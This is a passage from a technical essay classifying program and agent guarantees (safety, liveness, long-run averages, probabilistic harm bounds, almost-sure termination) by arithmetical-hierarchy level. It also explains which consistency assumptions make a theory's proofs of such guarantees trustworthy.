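One part of this guarantee, that the two runs never publish different values at the same position, is Π1 because a finite pair of runs can show a violation. A finite pair of runs can't show a violation of the other part, that neither sequence ends before the other, because a missing value may just be late. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, errors about this second part were the only ones that longer tests never removed.

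If the observer has a clock, the guarantee becomes the Π1 sentence "for every t, the two runs have published the same values after t steps". This guarantee is also stricter, because it rules out a program whose two runs publish the same values at different speeds.

Π2 here refers to quantifiers over numbers. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) instead applies the label to quantifiers over runs of a system, in policies that compare several runs. There, a policy is Π2 if it has the form "for every run there exists another run such that ...". The two classifications are unrelated, although confidentiality policies can be Π2 in both.

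### Long-run averages

Suppose a program p receives a score at every step, and let Avg(p, j) be the average of its first j scores. "The long-run average is at least c" is ambiguous because the average may never converge. For example, if scores of 0 and 1 come in alternating blocks, each nine times as long as everything before it, the average swings forever between about 0.91 at the end of a block of ones and about 0.09 at the end of a block of zeros.

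The *lower limit* of the averages is the highest level that they eventually stay above, apart from arbitrarily small shortfalls. In the example it is 1/11. The *upper limit* is the highest level that they keep returning to, again with arbitrarily small shortfalls, and it is 10/11. The two readings of the guarantee are:

- Lower limit at least c: for every m ≥ 1 there exists an i such that, for every j > i, Avg(p, j) ≥ c − 1/m.
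- Upper limit at least c: for every m ≥ 1 and every i there exists a j > i such that Avg(p, j) ≥ c − 1/m.

The lower limit gives a Π3 sentence. The upper limit gives a Π2 sentence, because its first two quantifiers are of the same kind and merge. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) gives the upper-limit condition in the same form for games where two players move a token along weighted edges. People who want an agent to perform well usually mean the lower limit, because an agent can meet the upper-limit guarantee while performing badly for longer and longer periods.

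The lower-limit guarantee is Π3-complete. The first of the proof's two steps adapts a construction from *Normal Numbers and the Borel Hierarchy* (Becher, Heiber and Slaman, 2013). Let S be a Π3 set, so that x is in S exactly when for every a there exists a b such that D(x, a, b, c) holds for every c.

1. *From the condition to a list of numbers.* For each a, run the trial-and-error search from the resources example, this time looking for a b that passes every test. A single program can run all these searches by giving each one infinitely many turns. Whenever the search for a drops a candidate, write a on a list. Then a appears only finitely often exactly when a suitable b exists for it, so x is in S exactly when no number appears infinitely often.
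2. *From the list to scores.* The program normally scores 1. When a new number a appears on the list, it continues to score 1 until its average is above 1 − 1/(a + 2), and then scores 0 until its average is no longer above that level.

If some a appears infinitely often, the average returns to 1 − 1/(a + 2) or below infinitely often, so the lower limit is less than 1. Now suppose no number appears infinitely often. Then for any N, only numbers above N appear on the list after some point. From then on, the program lowers its average only to levels above 1 − 1/(N + 2). The average may fall below these levels, but only slightly, because a single 0 after many scores hardly changes it. Since N was arbitrary, the lower limit is 1. So the program's long-run average, taken as the lower limit, is at least 1 exactly when x is in S. Multiplying every score by c gives the same result for any positive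 threshold c.

The upper limit needs only one search. Let the program score 0 while the search stays with a candidate. When the search drops its k-th candidate, let the program score 1 until its average exceeds 1 − 1/(k + 1). The upper limit is 1 if the search drops infinitely many candidates and 0 otherwise, so this guarantee is Π2-complete.

The same pattern appears in the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite sequences much as the arithmetical hierarchy ranks sets of numbers. Airey and colleagues study the "noise" of a number, which measures how often the best rules for predicting its digits go wrong in the long run. For noise, "lower limit at least s" is Π3-complete and "upper limit at least s" is Π2-complete. Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove (2024), in *A positional Π^0_3-complete objective*, prove that "the running total tends to infinity" is Π3-complete, again using lists in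 which no number appears infinitely often. They turn a list c₀, c₁, c₂, ... into the gains c₁ − c₀, c₂ − c₁, .... The total after k gains is cₖ − c₀, which tends to infinity exactly when no number appears infinitely often in the list.

A guarantee about an average can also fail when simpler guarantees hold. In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) note that a system may answer every request and still have an infinite average response time, because its delays keep growing. They also point out that no finite observation can refute a claim that the long-run average is at least v, or a claim that it is at most v.

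### Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli classify properties of runs by how many of a run's finite beginnings must pass a given test. This gives four basic classes, called safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence. ("Guarantee" is here the name of one class.) Two further classes, obligation and reactivity, are built from these using "and", "or" and "not".

A deterministic program with no input has exactly one run. For such a program, if the test is decidable, the classes match levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, because "infinitely many beginnings pass" means "for every i there exists a beginning longer than i that passes". The last column of the table gives the level when the program has an input x and the property must hold for every x.

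| Class | Which beginnings pass the test | Example | One run | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | Never performs the forbidden action | Π1 | Π1 |
| Guarantee | At least one | Eventually presses the button | Σ1 | Π2 |
| Obligation | Combination of safety and guarantee | If it ever takes the lock, it releases it at some point | Π2 and Σ2 | Π2 |
| Recurrence | Infinitely many | Reports to its overseer again and again | Π2 | Π2 |
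| Persistence | All but finitely many | From some point on never asks for more resources | Σ2 | Π3 |
| Reactivity | Combination of recurrence and persistence | If processes keep asking for the lock, it keeps granting it | Π3 and Σ3 | Π3 |

"Π2 and Σ2" means that the property can be written in either form. An obligation property combines Π1 and Σ1 conditions, and adding an unused quantifier turns each of these into a Π2 or Σ2 condition, as needed. The extra "for every x" in the last column merges with a leading "for every" but adds a quantifier block in front of a leading "there exists", so "eventually presses the button" is Σ1 for one run and Π2 for all inputs.

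"Answers every request" is a recurrence property when all the requests arrive in one run. Let a beginning of the run pass the test if its last step extends the unbroken series of answered requests that starts at request 0. If there are infinitely many requests, the program answers all of them exactly when infinitely many beginnings pass.

The six classes cover everything that standard temporal logic, a common notation for such properties, can express. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) uses them to classify possible goals for a learning agent. Casares and colleagues note that every property a finite automaton can recognise, including every property expressible in temporal logic, is both Π3 and Σ3 in the Borel hierarchy. The lower-limit average is Π3-complete, and therefore not Σ3, so the six classes do not cover it.

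Endless input streams make a larger difference here than they did for safety. Suppose p reads a stream of bits, at most one per step, and must eventually press the button on every stream. This is still a Σ1 guarantee:

there exists a t such that p has pressed the button within t steps of reading w, for every string w of t bits.

If there were no such t, there would be strings of every length on which p had not yet pressed the button. These strings would form an infinite tree with at most two branches at each point, so by Kőnig's lemma the tree would contain an infinite path. That path would be a stream on which p never presses the button. The same argument shows that recurrence properties are no higher than Π2.

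The argument fails for persistence properties, and the guarantee is no longer arithmetical. *The aperiodic Domino problem in higher dimension* (2022) cites a theorem about nondeterministic machines, which may have a choice of moves at each step: the problem of whether such a machine has a run that visits a given state infinitely often is Σ¹₁-complete. Σ¹₁ formulas begin with "there exists an infinite sequence of bits", and a Σ¹₁-complete set lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If a program p takes the machine's choices from its input stream, the negation becomes "on every stream, from some point on, p never visits this state". So no single arithmetical formula expresses "on every stream, p eventually stops asking for more resources" for all programs p.

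### Splitting a property into safety and liveness

In 1985, Alpern and Schneider gave the standard definition of liveness. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be extended to a full run that satisfies it. "Eventually presses the button" is one, because whatever the program has done so far, it could still press the button next. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

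The proof is easiest to follow in Manna and Pnueli's version. In terms of the bad prefixes of P, the beginnings that no continuation can repair, the two properties are:

- A: the run has no bad prefix.
- B: the run satisfies P or has a bad prefix.

A is a safety property because a run that violates A has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix also violates A. B is a liveness property because every beginning has a continuation that satisfies B. Every continuation of a bad prefix satisfies B, and any other beginning has a continuation that satisfies P and therefore B. A run that satisfies both A and B has no bad prefix, so it satisfies P. Conversely, a run that satisfies P has no bad prefix, so it satisfies both A and B.

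Alpern and Schneider's example is total correctness, which means that a program stops with a right answer. A beginning of a run is a bad prefix if the program has stopped with a wrong answer, so the safety part, A, is "the program never stops with a wrong answer", or partial correctness. The liveness part, B, is "the program stops with a right or wrong answer", or termination. If we can recognise right answers mechanically, partial correctness on all inputs is Π1, while termination and total correctness on all inputs are both Π2. A developer can then prove the Π1 part separately.

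For properties that a deterministic finite automaton recognises, the split into safety and liveness parts is mechanical. Alpern and Schneider's automata accept a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. To obtain the safety part, Alpern and Schneider delete the states that cannot reach an accepting state and make all remaining states accepting. For the liveness part, they delete the same states, then send every run that would get stuck to a new accepting state, where it stays forever.

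### Liveness and "not Π1" are different notions

The safety part of a guarantee may be above Π1, so the theorem doesn't split every guarantee into a Π1 part and a remainder. "Never launches a program that fails to halt" is a safety property but gives a Π2 guarantee. Total correctness is also above Π1, although it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Confidentiality compares two runs, so the definitions of safety and liveness, which concern one run at a time, don't apply to it.

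A property that requires every finite beginning of a run to pass some decidable test is a safety property. The only property that is both safety and liveness is the trivial one that every run satisfies, so a non-trivial liveness property never has this form. The set of programs that satisfy it can still have a low level, because the level depends only on the runs that programs actually produce, whereas liveness depends on all conceivable runs. For example, "some program could produce this run" is a liveness property, because a program can produce any finite beginning followed by endless zeros. It is non-trivial because there are more infinite runs than programs. Every deterministic program without input satisfies it, so a procedure that decides which of these programs do can always answer yes.

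Liveness properties also do not all belong to one level above Π1. Pressing the button (Σ1), reporting again and again (Π2), eventually never asking for resources again (Σ2) and having an average with a high lower limit (Π3) are all liveness properties, because any finite beginning can be continued in a way that satisfies them. Manna and Pnueli show that every property in any of their non-safety classes is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property in that class, and they describe the two classifications as in some sense orthogonal.

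A second theorem of Alpern and Schneider gives further reason to doubt the label. If there are at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, "the register never reads 7" is the intersection of "the register never reads 7, or from some point on it reads only 0" and "the register never reads 7, or from some point on it reads only 1". Each is a liveness property, since any beginning can continue with endless zeros or endless ones. No run ends in both ways, so a run that satisfies both properties never reads 7. Their intersection gives a Π1 guarantee.

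Every guarantee in the table below is complete for its level.

| Guarantee about p | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Never performs the forbidden action | ∀x ∀t not Bad(p, x, t) | Π1 |
| Eventually presses the button | ∃t Press(p, t) | Σ1 |
| Answers every request | ∀n ∃t Answer(p, n, t) | Π2 |
| Published output does not depend on the secret (no clock) | ∀h ∀j ∀a ∀t ∃u (if Pub(p, h, j, a, t), then Pub(p, 1 − h, j, a, u)) | Π2 |
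| Upper limit of the average score is at least c | ∀m ≥ 1 ∀i ∃j > i Avg(p, j) ≥ c − 1/m | Π2 |
| From some point on never asks for more resources | ∃s ∀t > s not Ask(p, t) | Σ2 |
| Lower limit of the average score is at least c | ∀m ≥ 1 ∃i ∀j > i Avg(p, j) ≥ c − 1/m | Π3 |

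## Where do guarantees about probabilities fall?

A program that makes random choices may perform the forbidden action by chance. For example, an agent that picks a temporary password at random could pick one that an attacker guesses on the first attempt. A realistic guarantee therefore limits the probability of the forbidden action. Some of these limits are Π1, but a small change in wording, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", can move a guarantee to a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

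### Four kinds of bound

Let p be a program that takes no input and flips fair coins, and let h(t) be the probability that p performs the forbidden action within t steps. We can compute h(t) by simulating p for t steps under every possible outcome of its flips and adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in which it performs the action. There are finitely many outcomes, so h(t) is a rational number that a program can compute exactly. It never falls as t grows, because a run that has performed the action within t steps has also performed it within any larger number of steps. The probability h that p ever performs the action is the limit of h(t) as t grows. These are probabilities in a model where the coins are fair and independent.

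For a rational number ε between 0 and 1, the possible bounds on h are:

| Bound | Formula | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has probability at most ε | ∀t h(t) ≤ ε | Π1 |
| Harm has probability more than ε | ∃t h(t) > ε | Σ1 |
| Harm has probability less than ε | ∃m ≥ 1 ∀t h(t) ≤ ε − 1/m | Σ2 |
| Harm has probability at least ε | ∀m ≥ 1 ∃t h(t) > ε − 1/m | Π2 |

The values h(t) come arbitrarily close to h but never exceed it, so h is more than ε exactly when some h(t) is. The limit h is less than ε exactly when, for some m, every h(t) is at least 1/m below ε. The formula has to begin by asserting that such an m exists, because if it only said that every h(t) is below ε, the limit could still equal ε.

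If p has an input x and the bound must hold for every x, "at most ε" is still Π1 and "at least ε" is still Π2, but "less than ε" becomes Π3. When ε = 0, "at most ε" is equivalent to saying that p doesn't perform the forbidden action on any sequence of flips, because every finite sequence of flips has a positive probability.

Guarantees of success usually set a lower bound. Let s(t) be the probability that p has pressed the button within t steps. "Success has probability at least 1 − δ" is the Π2 sentence

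for every m ≥ 1 there exists a t such that s(t) > 1 − δ − 1/m.

"More than 1 − δ" is only Σ1, so if it is true, a long enough simulation proves it. Someone who wants a success rate of at least 99% can therefore search for a t with s(t) ≥ 0.99. The search succeeds if the true probability is above 99%, but may go on forever if it is exactly 99%.

A lower bound on success can also be Π1 if we already know that p reaches either success or a recognisable failure with probability 1. "Success has probability at least 1 − δ" is then equivalent to "failure has probability at most δ". Without that knowledge, p may have a positive probability of running forever without reaching either.

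### A program that stays below 1/128 at every step

Suppose p flips eight coins in its first step. If any of the first seven shows tails, p stops safely. If all seven show heads, p performs the forbidden action as soon as it sees one more head, either on the eighth coin or on one of the single coins that it flips at each later step. The forbidden action then first occurs at step t with probability 2^−(t+7), and adding these up gives

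h(t) = 1/128 − 2^−(t+7).

The limit is 1/128, so "at most 1/128" is true and "less than 1/128" is false. But every finite test gives a value below 1/128, even if the tester computes h(t) exactly. For a version of the program that stops safely after 100 steps, "less than 1/128" is true, although the two programs behave identically for those 100 steps and their probabilities of harm differ by only 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

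Nobody has a practical reason to care about such a difference, so it makes sense to state limits on harm with "at most". Anyone who needs a strict bound can use "at most" with a slightly smaller number. For example, "at most 1/129" is Π1 and implies "less than 1/128", though the original program does not satisfy it.

The bound of 1/128 has a short proof that resembles an invariant. The proof assigns the value 1/128 to the starting state, 0 to any state in which p has stopped safely, and 1 to every other state. From the start, p moves to a state of value 1 with probability 1/128 and to a state of value 0 otherwise, so the average value stays at 1/128. Later steps do not change the value. The probability of being in a state of value 1 is therefore 1/128 at every step t, and h(t) cannot be larger. Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

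Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, give general rules for proving bounds on the probability that a program halts. Their certificates are *stochastic invariants*, each a set of states with an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving it. A single stochastic invariant whose set contains no halting state proves an upper bound on the probability of halting. To prove that the program halts with probability at least 1 − p, their rule requires a stochastic invariant with bound p + 1/n for every n, such that with probability 1 the program either halts inside the set or leaves it. The "for every n" matches the leading quantifier of the Π2 formula. An earlier rule by Chatterjee and colleagues required only one invariant, with the exact bound p, and Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana found an example for which it is incorrect.

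### Expected harm and expected benefit

The same formulas apply to expectations of nonnegative quantities. Suppose each step of p causes some nonnegative rational amount of harm, and let H(t) be the expected total over the first t steps. H(t) is computable and never falls, so "expected harm is at most c" is Π1. For a benefit defined the same way, "expected benefit is at least c" is Π2. Unlike a probability, an expectation can be infinite. "Expected harm is finite" is Σ2, because it means that there exists a c such that H(t) ≤ c for every t.

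*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* proves that these levels are the lowest possible for claims about the expected value of a program's output. The claim that this value is more than q is Σ1-complete, the claim that it is less than q is Σ2-complete, and the claim that it is exactly q is Π2-complete. An algorithm can therefore list all the lower bounds on a program's expected harm, but no algorithm can list all the upper bounds.

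These results depend on the quantity never being negative. The variance of an output is its expected square minus the square of its expectation. Both terms grow as the simulation gets longer, so their difference can rise or fall. *Inferring Covariances for Probabilistic Programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2016) proves that "the variance is more than q" and "the variance is less than q" are both Σ2-complete. Their negations, "at most q" and "at least q", are therefore Π2-complete, so neither is Π1. The same problem affects net benefit, meaning expected benefit minus expected harm. If both expectations are finite, "the net benefit is at most q" and "the net benefit is at least q" are Π2, and in general no lower.

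A limit on future benefit can instead make a lower bound on expected benefit Π1. Suppose the benefit at step t is at most 2⁻ᵗ, and let B(t) be the expected benefit of the first t steps. The later steps can add at most 2⁻ᵗ in total, so "expected benefit is at least c" is equivalent to the Π1 sentence "for every t, B(t) + 2⁻ᵗ ≥ c".

### Halting with probability 1

A program that flips a coin until it sees heads halts with probability 1 (almost-sure termination), although it would run forever if every flip came up tails. The guarantee "p halts on every sequence of flips" is Σ1, by the same argument from Kőnig's lemma as for pressing the button on every stream. The guarantee "p halts with probability 1" allows exceptions of total probability zero, which raises its level. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* proves that it is Π2-complete.

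The proof reduces the question of whether an ordinary program q halts on every input to the question of whether a probabilistic program halts with probability 1. The probabilistic program flips a fair coin until the first head, counts the tails before it, and runs q on that count, which equals i with probability 2^−(i+1). If q halts on every input, the new program halts with probability 1. If q runs forever on some i, the new program runs forever with probability at least 2^−(i+1).

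If the new program performs the forbidden action whenever it halts, the same translation shows that "harm has probability less than 1" is Σ2-complete. The result extends to a smaller ε if the program first makes a random choice and continues only with probability ε.

Whether an ordinary program halts on a given input is a Σ1 question, and whether it halts on every input is a Π2 question. For probabilistic programs, almost-sure termination (halting with probability 1) is Π2-complete in both cases. The single-input case is already this hard because a probabilistic program can pick an input at random, with every input having a positive chance, and run an ordinary program on it. It then halts with probability 1 exactly when the ordinary program halts on every input.

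Finite expected running time is a stricter requirement than stopping with probability 1. For example, a counter that starts at 1, goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at 0 will stop with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite. Finite expected running time is Σ2-complete for one input and Π3-complete for all inputs. Stopping with probability 1 is Π2-complete for one input, and neither Σ2 nor Π2 contains the other.

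The reduction behind the Σ2 result turns any ordinary program q into a random program whose expected running time is finite exactly when q fails to halt on some input. The random program simulates q on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, one step at a time, and flips a coin after each step to decide whether to stop. It reaches round x with probability 2⁻ˣ. If the simulation of q halts on an input in round x, the program runs for 2ˣ extra steps, which adds 1 to the expected running time, and then moves on to the next input. If q halts on every input, this happens in infinitely many rounds and the expectation is infinite. If q runs forever on some input, the program never gets past that input, so it adds 1 only finitely many times and the expectation is finite.

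*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) extends these results to programs in which an adversary makes some of the choices. Deciding whether such a program halts with probability 1 against every adversary is still Π2-complete. For expected running time, the complexity depends on whether the bound may vary with the adversary. Deciding whether one finite bound holds for all adversaries is Σ2-complete, but deciding whether the expected running time is finite for each adversary is Π¹₁-complete, which puts it above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

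A simple game shows how the two can differ. In each round the adversary either continues, and the program halts with probability 1/2, or ends the game, which takes another 4ⁿ steps if n rounds have passed. An adversary who plans to end the game after n rounds gets that far with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so this plan adds 2ⁿ steps to the expected running time. The expected time is finite for every n, but no single bound holds for all n.

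The guarantees "harm has probability at most ε" and "expected harm is at most c" remain Π1 when they must hold whatever an adversary does, provided the adversary has finitely many options at each step. There are then only finitely many strategies for the first t steps, so a program can compute the highest probability of harm that any of them achieves in those steps. An adversary who can push the probability above ε must do so within some finite number of steps, so checking each t in turn would eventually find any violation.

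### Safety and liveness for numbers and probabilities

Two groups have extended the definitions of safety and liveness beyond properties that a run either has or lacks. Henzinger and colleagues assign a value to each run. They call the value safe if every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" can be refuted from some finite beginning of the run, and co-safe if the same holds for "at most v". A run's shortest response time is safe, because one quick answer refutes the claim that all answers take at least v seconds. Its longest response time and its total harm are co-safe. The terminology can mislead, because "the value is at most v" is an ordinary safety property when the value is *co-safe*.

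Henzinger and colleagues also prove that a value is co-safe exactly when it is the least upper bound of a sequence of numbers, one for each finite beginning of the run. The probability h belongs to a whole program rather than a single run, but it is likewise the least upper bound of the numbers h(t). A finite computation can therefore refute a false claim that h is at most ε, but not always a false claim that h is at least ε. This matches the levels of the two claims, which are Π1 and Π2 respectively.

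*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) builds probabilities into Alpern and Schneider's definitions by replacing the single run with the tree of all possible runs, in which every branch has a probability. It also replaces finite beginnings of a run with finite-depth beginnings of the tree, and otherwise keeps the definitions the same.

"The system reaches a bad state with probability at most 1/2" is a safety property, because any tree that violates it exceeds 1/2 at some finite depth. The same statement with "less than 1/2" is not a safety property. In a counterexample from Katoen and colleagues, the system at each step stays where it is with probability 0.2, moves to the bad state with probability 0.4, and moves to a harmless final state with probability 0.4. It reaches the bad state within t steps with probability (1 − 0.2ᵗ)/2, which is below 1/2 for every t. The probability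 that it ever reaches the bad state is exactly 1/2, so the system violates the property, but no finite depth shows the violation. "Less than 1/2" is not a liveness property either, because once the probability has passed 1/2, no continuation of the tree can lower it.

For upper bounds on harm, this classification agrees with the arithmetical one. A bound of "at most" gives a safety property and a Π1 sentence, while "less than" gives neither. For lower bounds on success, this classification groups together claims that the arithmetical one separates. "The system eventually reaches a good state with probability at least 1/2" and the same claim with "more than 1/2" are both liveness properties, but the first is Π2 and the second is Σ1.

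Alpern and Schneider's theorem still holds in this setting, so every property of trees is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. An example is the guarantee "with probability at least 0.99, p finishes its task without first performing the forbidden action". By a result of Katoen and colleagues, its safety part is "with probability at least 0.99, p either finishes its task without first performing the forbidden action or runs forever without performing it". This is equivalent to "with probability at most 0.01, p performs the forbidden action before finishing its task", which is Π1.

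## Why does a consistent theory prove no false Π1 guarantee?

A proof of Safe(p) in a theory T shows that Safe(p) follows from T's axioms. If the axioms are true of the whole numbers, then p is safe, but people may have little reason to be sure the axioms are true, particularly if some of them are about infinite sets. For Π1 sentences, a weaker assumption is enough. If T is consistent, every Π1 sentence it proves is true.

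### From a false theorem to a contradiction

Suppose that T proves Safe(p), but p is not safe.

1. There are then an input x₀ and a step count t₀ such that p, run on x₀, performs the forbidden action within t₀ steps.
2. "On some input, p performs the forbidden action" is therefore a true Σ1 sentence. T proves it from a record of this run, as any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic can.
3. T therefore proves that Safe(p) is false.
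4. T also proves Safe(p), so T is inconsistent.

Kang and Kim give essentially this argument for Safe(p). It works for any Π1 sentence, with a number that fails the check in place of the violating run. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Π1 sentences, so a theory is consistent exactly when it is sound for Π1 sentences.

The argument assumes only that T is consistent and contains basic arithmetic. Even if some of T's axioms are false of the whole numbers, its Π1 theorems are still true.

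The result applies but doesn't help when someone adds Safe(p) to PA as a new axiom and then proves it in one line. If p is unsafe, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so nobody can know that it is consistent without already knowing that p is safe. Kang and Kim therefore require people to fix the theory before choosing the statement to prove.

The argument is also useful when T is inconsistent. It builds a contradiction in T from the proof of Safe(p) and a record of the violating run. If T is at least as strong as PA, the length of this contradiction is at most polynomial in the combined length of the proof and the record. So if every contradiction in T is extremely long, a program with a short proof of safety can misbehave only after a very long run.

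### The same argument as a theorem of arithmetic

A weak theory can carry out this reasoning about T. Elementary arithmetic (EA) is Robinson arithmetic plus exponentiation and induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. For every theory T that extends EA, EA proves:

Con(T) if and only if every Π1 sentence that T proves is true.

The right-hand side uses the word "true". Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define truth for all its sentences at once. It can define truth for Π1 sentences, because the Π1 sentence with code s is true exactly when every number passes the check that s describes. *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) uses a definition of this kind for each level of the hierarchy. Soundness for any one level can therefore be stated as a single sentence of arithmetic, but soundness for all levels together cannot.

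One direction of the equivalence is that a theory sound for Π1 sentences is consistent. Such a theory does not prove 0 = 1, which counts as Π1 and is false.

For the other direction, we reason in EA and suppose that T proves a false Π1 sentence, so some number a fails the sentence's check. EA proves that whenever a number fails such a check, T proves that it fails, because EA can describe how to construct the proof from that number. T therefore proves both the sentence and its negation, so Con(T) fails. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, makes the same observation about PA while studying agents that build successors. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which is Π1 if a program can compute whether the world still exists at time t.

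The equivalence lets us derive a strong theory's Π1 theorems in a weak theory that assumes the strong one is consistent. Suppose standard set theory proves Safe(p). EA then proves "set theory proves Safe(p)", because this is a true Σ1 sentence. If we add the single axiom "set theory is consistent" to EA, then Safe(p) follows. Someone who doubts that infinite sets exist, but accepts that the axioms about them are consistent, can therefore rely on every safety proof that uses those axioms. A consistent T does not prove Con(T), so we cannot use the equivalence within T to prove that all of T's own Π1 theorems are true.

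### A false proof that a program will press the button

A consistent theory can still prove false Σ1 sentences. The standard example is the theory W, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

Let W be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", which is the negation of Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is W. If W were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Yet W's extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

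Now let r search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, like the earlier program built from Con(PA), but press a button if it finds one. W proves

there exists a t such that Press(r, t),

but r will search forever without pressing anything. W also proves false Π2 guarantees. Consider a program that receives requests and carries out the whole of r's search before it answers any of them. W proves that this program answers every request, although it never answers one.

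The argument for Π1 sentences fails here because no finite run of r can show that W's theorem is false. The theorem is false because r never presses the button. For each particular number t, W does prove that r has not pressed the button within t steps, but no single proof in W combines these infinitely many theorems into "r never presses the button". So W can prove that r presses the button at some step, and also rule out each particular step, while remaining consistent.

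We can also see the difference by looking at a model of W, which is a structure in which all its axioms hold. W has a model because it is consistent. The model contains the ordinary whole numbers, followed by extra elements larger than all of them. One of these extra elements counts as a proof of 0 = 1 in the model. The step at which r presses is also an extra element, so no actual run reaches it. A sentence that begins "there exists" can therefore hold in the model only because of an extra element. But a Π1 sentence that holds in the model holds for every element, including all the ordinary numbers, so it is true.

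W's only mistakes about safety are proofs that a safe program is unsafe. If r is written to perform the forbidden action instead of pressing the button, W proves that r is unsafe, although r is safe. A gatekeeper that used W would wrongly reject this program, but no proof in W would lead it to admit an unsafe one.

### What each level of guarantee requires

The theory W is consistent, but it contradicts a true Π1 sentence, namely Con(PA). A theory is *1-consistent* if no contradiction follows when we add true Π1 sentences to it, and *n-consistent* if the same holds for true Πn sentences. Łełyk and Walsh state the general result, which EA proves for every theory T that extends it. The following are equivalent:

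- T is n-consistent.
- T is sound for Σn sentences.
- T is sound for Π(n+1) sentences.

The case n = 1 shows how the proof works. Suppose that T proves "p answers every request", but p never answers request 5. Then "p never answers request 5" is a true Π1 sentence. T proves that p does answer request 5, so adding this true sentence to T gives a contradiction, and T is not 1-consistent. In general:

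1. *n-consistency implies soundness for Π(n+1).* A Π(n+1) sentence has the form "for every a, A(a)", where A(a) is Σn. If it is false, A(a) is false for some particular a, so "not A(a)" is a true Πn sentence. If T proved the Π(n+1) sentence, it would also prove A(a) and so contradict a true Πn sentence.
2. *Soundness for Π(n+1) implies soundness for Σn.* Adding an unused "for every" to the front of a Σn sentence makes it Π(n+1).
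3. *Soundness for Σn implies n-consistency.* If a true Πn sentence contradicted T, then T would prove its negation, which is a false Σn sentence.

When n = 0, these sentences have only bounded quantifiers, and T already proves all the true ones. So 0-consistency is ordinary consistency, and the equivalence again implies that T is consistent exactly when it is sound for Π1 sentences.

Trusting T about a single press of a button therefore requires the same assumption, 1-consistency, as trusting it about answers to infinitely many requests, although the first guarantee is Σ1 and the second is Π2. The following table gives the assumption for each kind of guarantee. Its second column gives the level of the sentence that expresses the assumption.

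| Assumption about T | Its own level | Theorems that are then true | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Π1 | Π1 | Never performs the forbidden action; harm has probability at most ε |
| 1-consistent | Π2 | Also Σ1 and Π2 | Eventually presses the button; answers every request; halts with probability 1 |
| 2-consistent | Π3 | Also Σ2 and Π3 | From some point on never asks for more resources; harm has probability less than ε; lower limit of the average score is at least c |

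No row follows from the one above it. W separates the first two. To separate the second and third, let V be PA plus the axiom "PA is not 1-consistent". By the equivalence, this axiom is equivalent to "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". Consider a program that searches the proofs in PA for theorems of the form "there exists an a such that D(a)". When it finds one, it tests 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches a number that satisfies D, then requests more resources and moves on to the next theorem. All of PA's Σ1 theorems are true, so each search ends and the program requests resources infinitely often. But V proves that the program reaches a false theorem and searches forever, and therefore that it eventually stops requesting resources.

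V is nevertheless 1-consistent. Suppose a contradiction followed from V and a true Π1 sentence A. Then PA + A would prove that PA is 1-consistent and that A is true, and hence that PA + A is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + A would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because all its axioms are true. So whenever V proves that a program answers every request, the program does, even though V proves something false about this program's requests for resources.

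Most mathematicians believe that the axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, which would make PA sound. A sound theory is n-consistent for every n, so for them the differences between the rows don't matter in practice for proofs in PA. The differences matter more for a theory whose axioms nobody clearly understands, or one that someone else supplies with extra axioms. The main evidence for such a theory may be that people have used it for a long time without finding a contradiction. This is some evidence of consistency, because a search would eventually find a contradiction in an inconsistent theory. It is much weaker evidence of 1-consistency. People could work in W forever without deriving a contradiction, and watching the program r for any finite time would not show that it never presses its button.

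### The Riemann hypothesis as a Π1 sentence

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of a certain function of complex numbers, the zeta function, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This hypothesis governs how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. In its original form it is about complex numbers, so it isn't obviously an arithmetical sentence at all, but mathematicians have found equivalent statements about whole numbers. Jeffrey Lagarias published a simple one in 2002. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when

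for every n ≥ 1, σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ).

For n = 12 the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. The right-hand side is about 28.3, so the inequality only just holds.

The right-hand side is usually not a fraction, so a program can only approximate it. Let R(n, k) be a fraction that a program computes to within 2⁻ᵏ of the right-hand side. Lagarias's inequality is then equivalent to "for every n and every k, σ(n) ≤ R(n, k) + 2⁻ᵏ", because if the original inequality fails for some n, the new one fails for that n once k is large enough. For given n and k, a program can check the new inequality by comparing two fractions, so the sentence is Π1. The Riemann hypothesis, like Goldbach's conjecture, is therefore equivalent to the safety of a search program.

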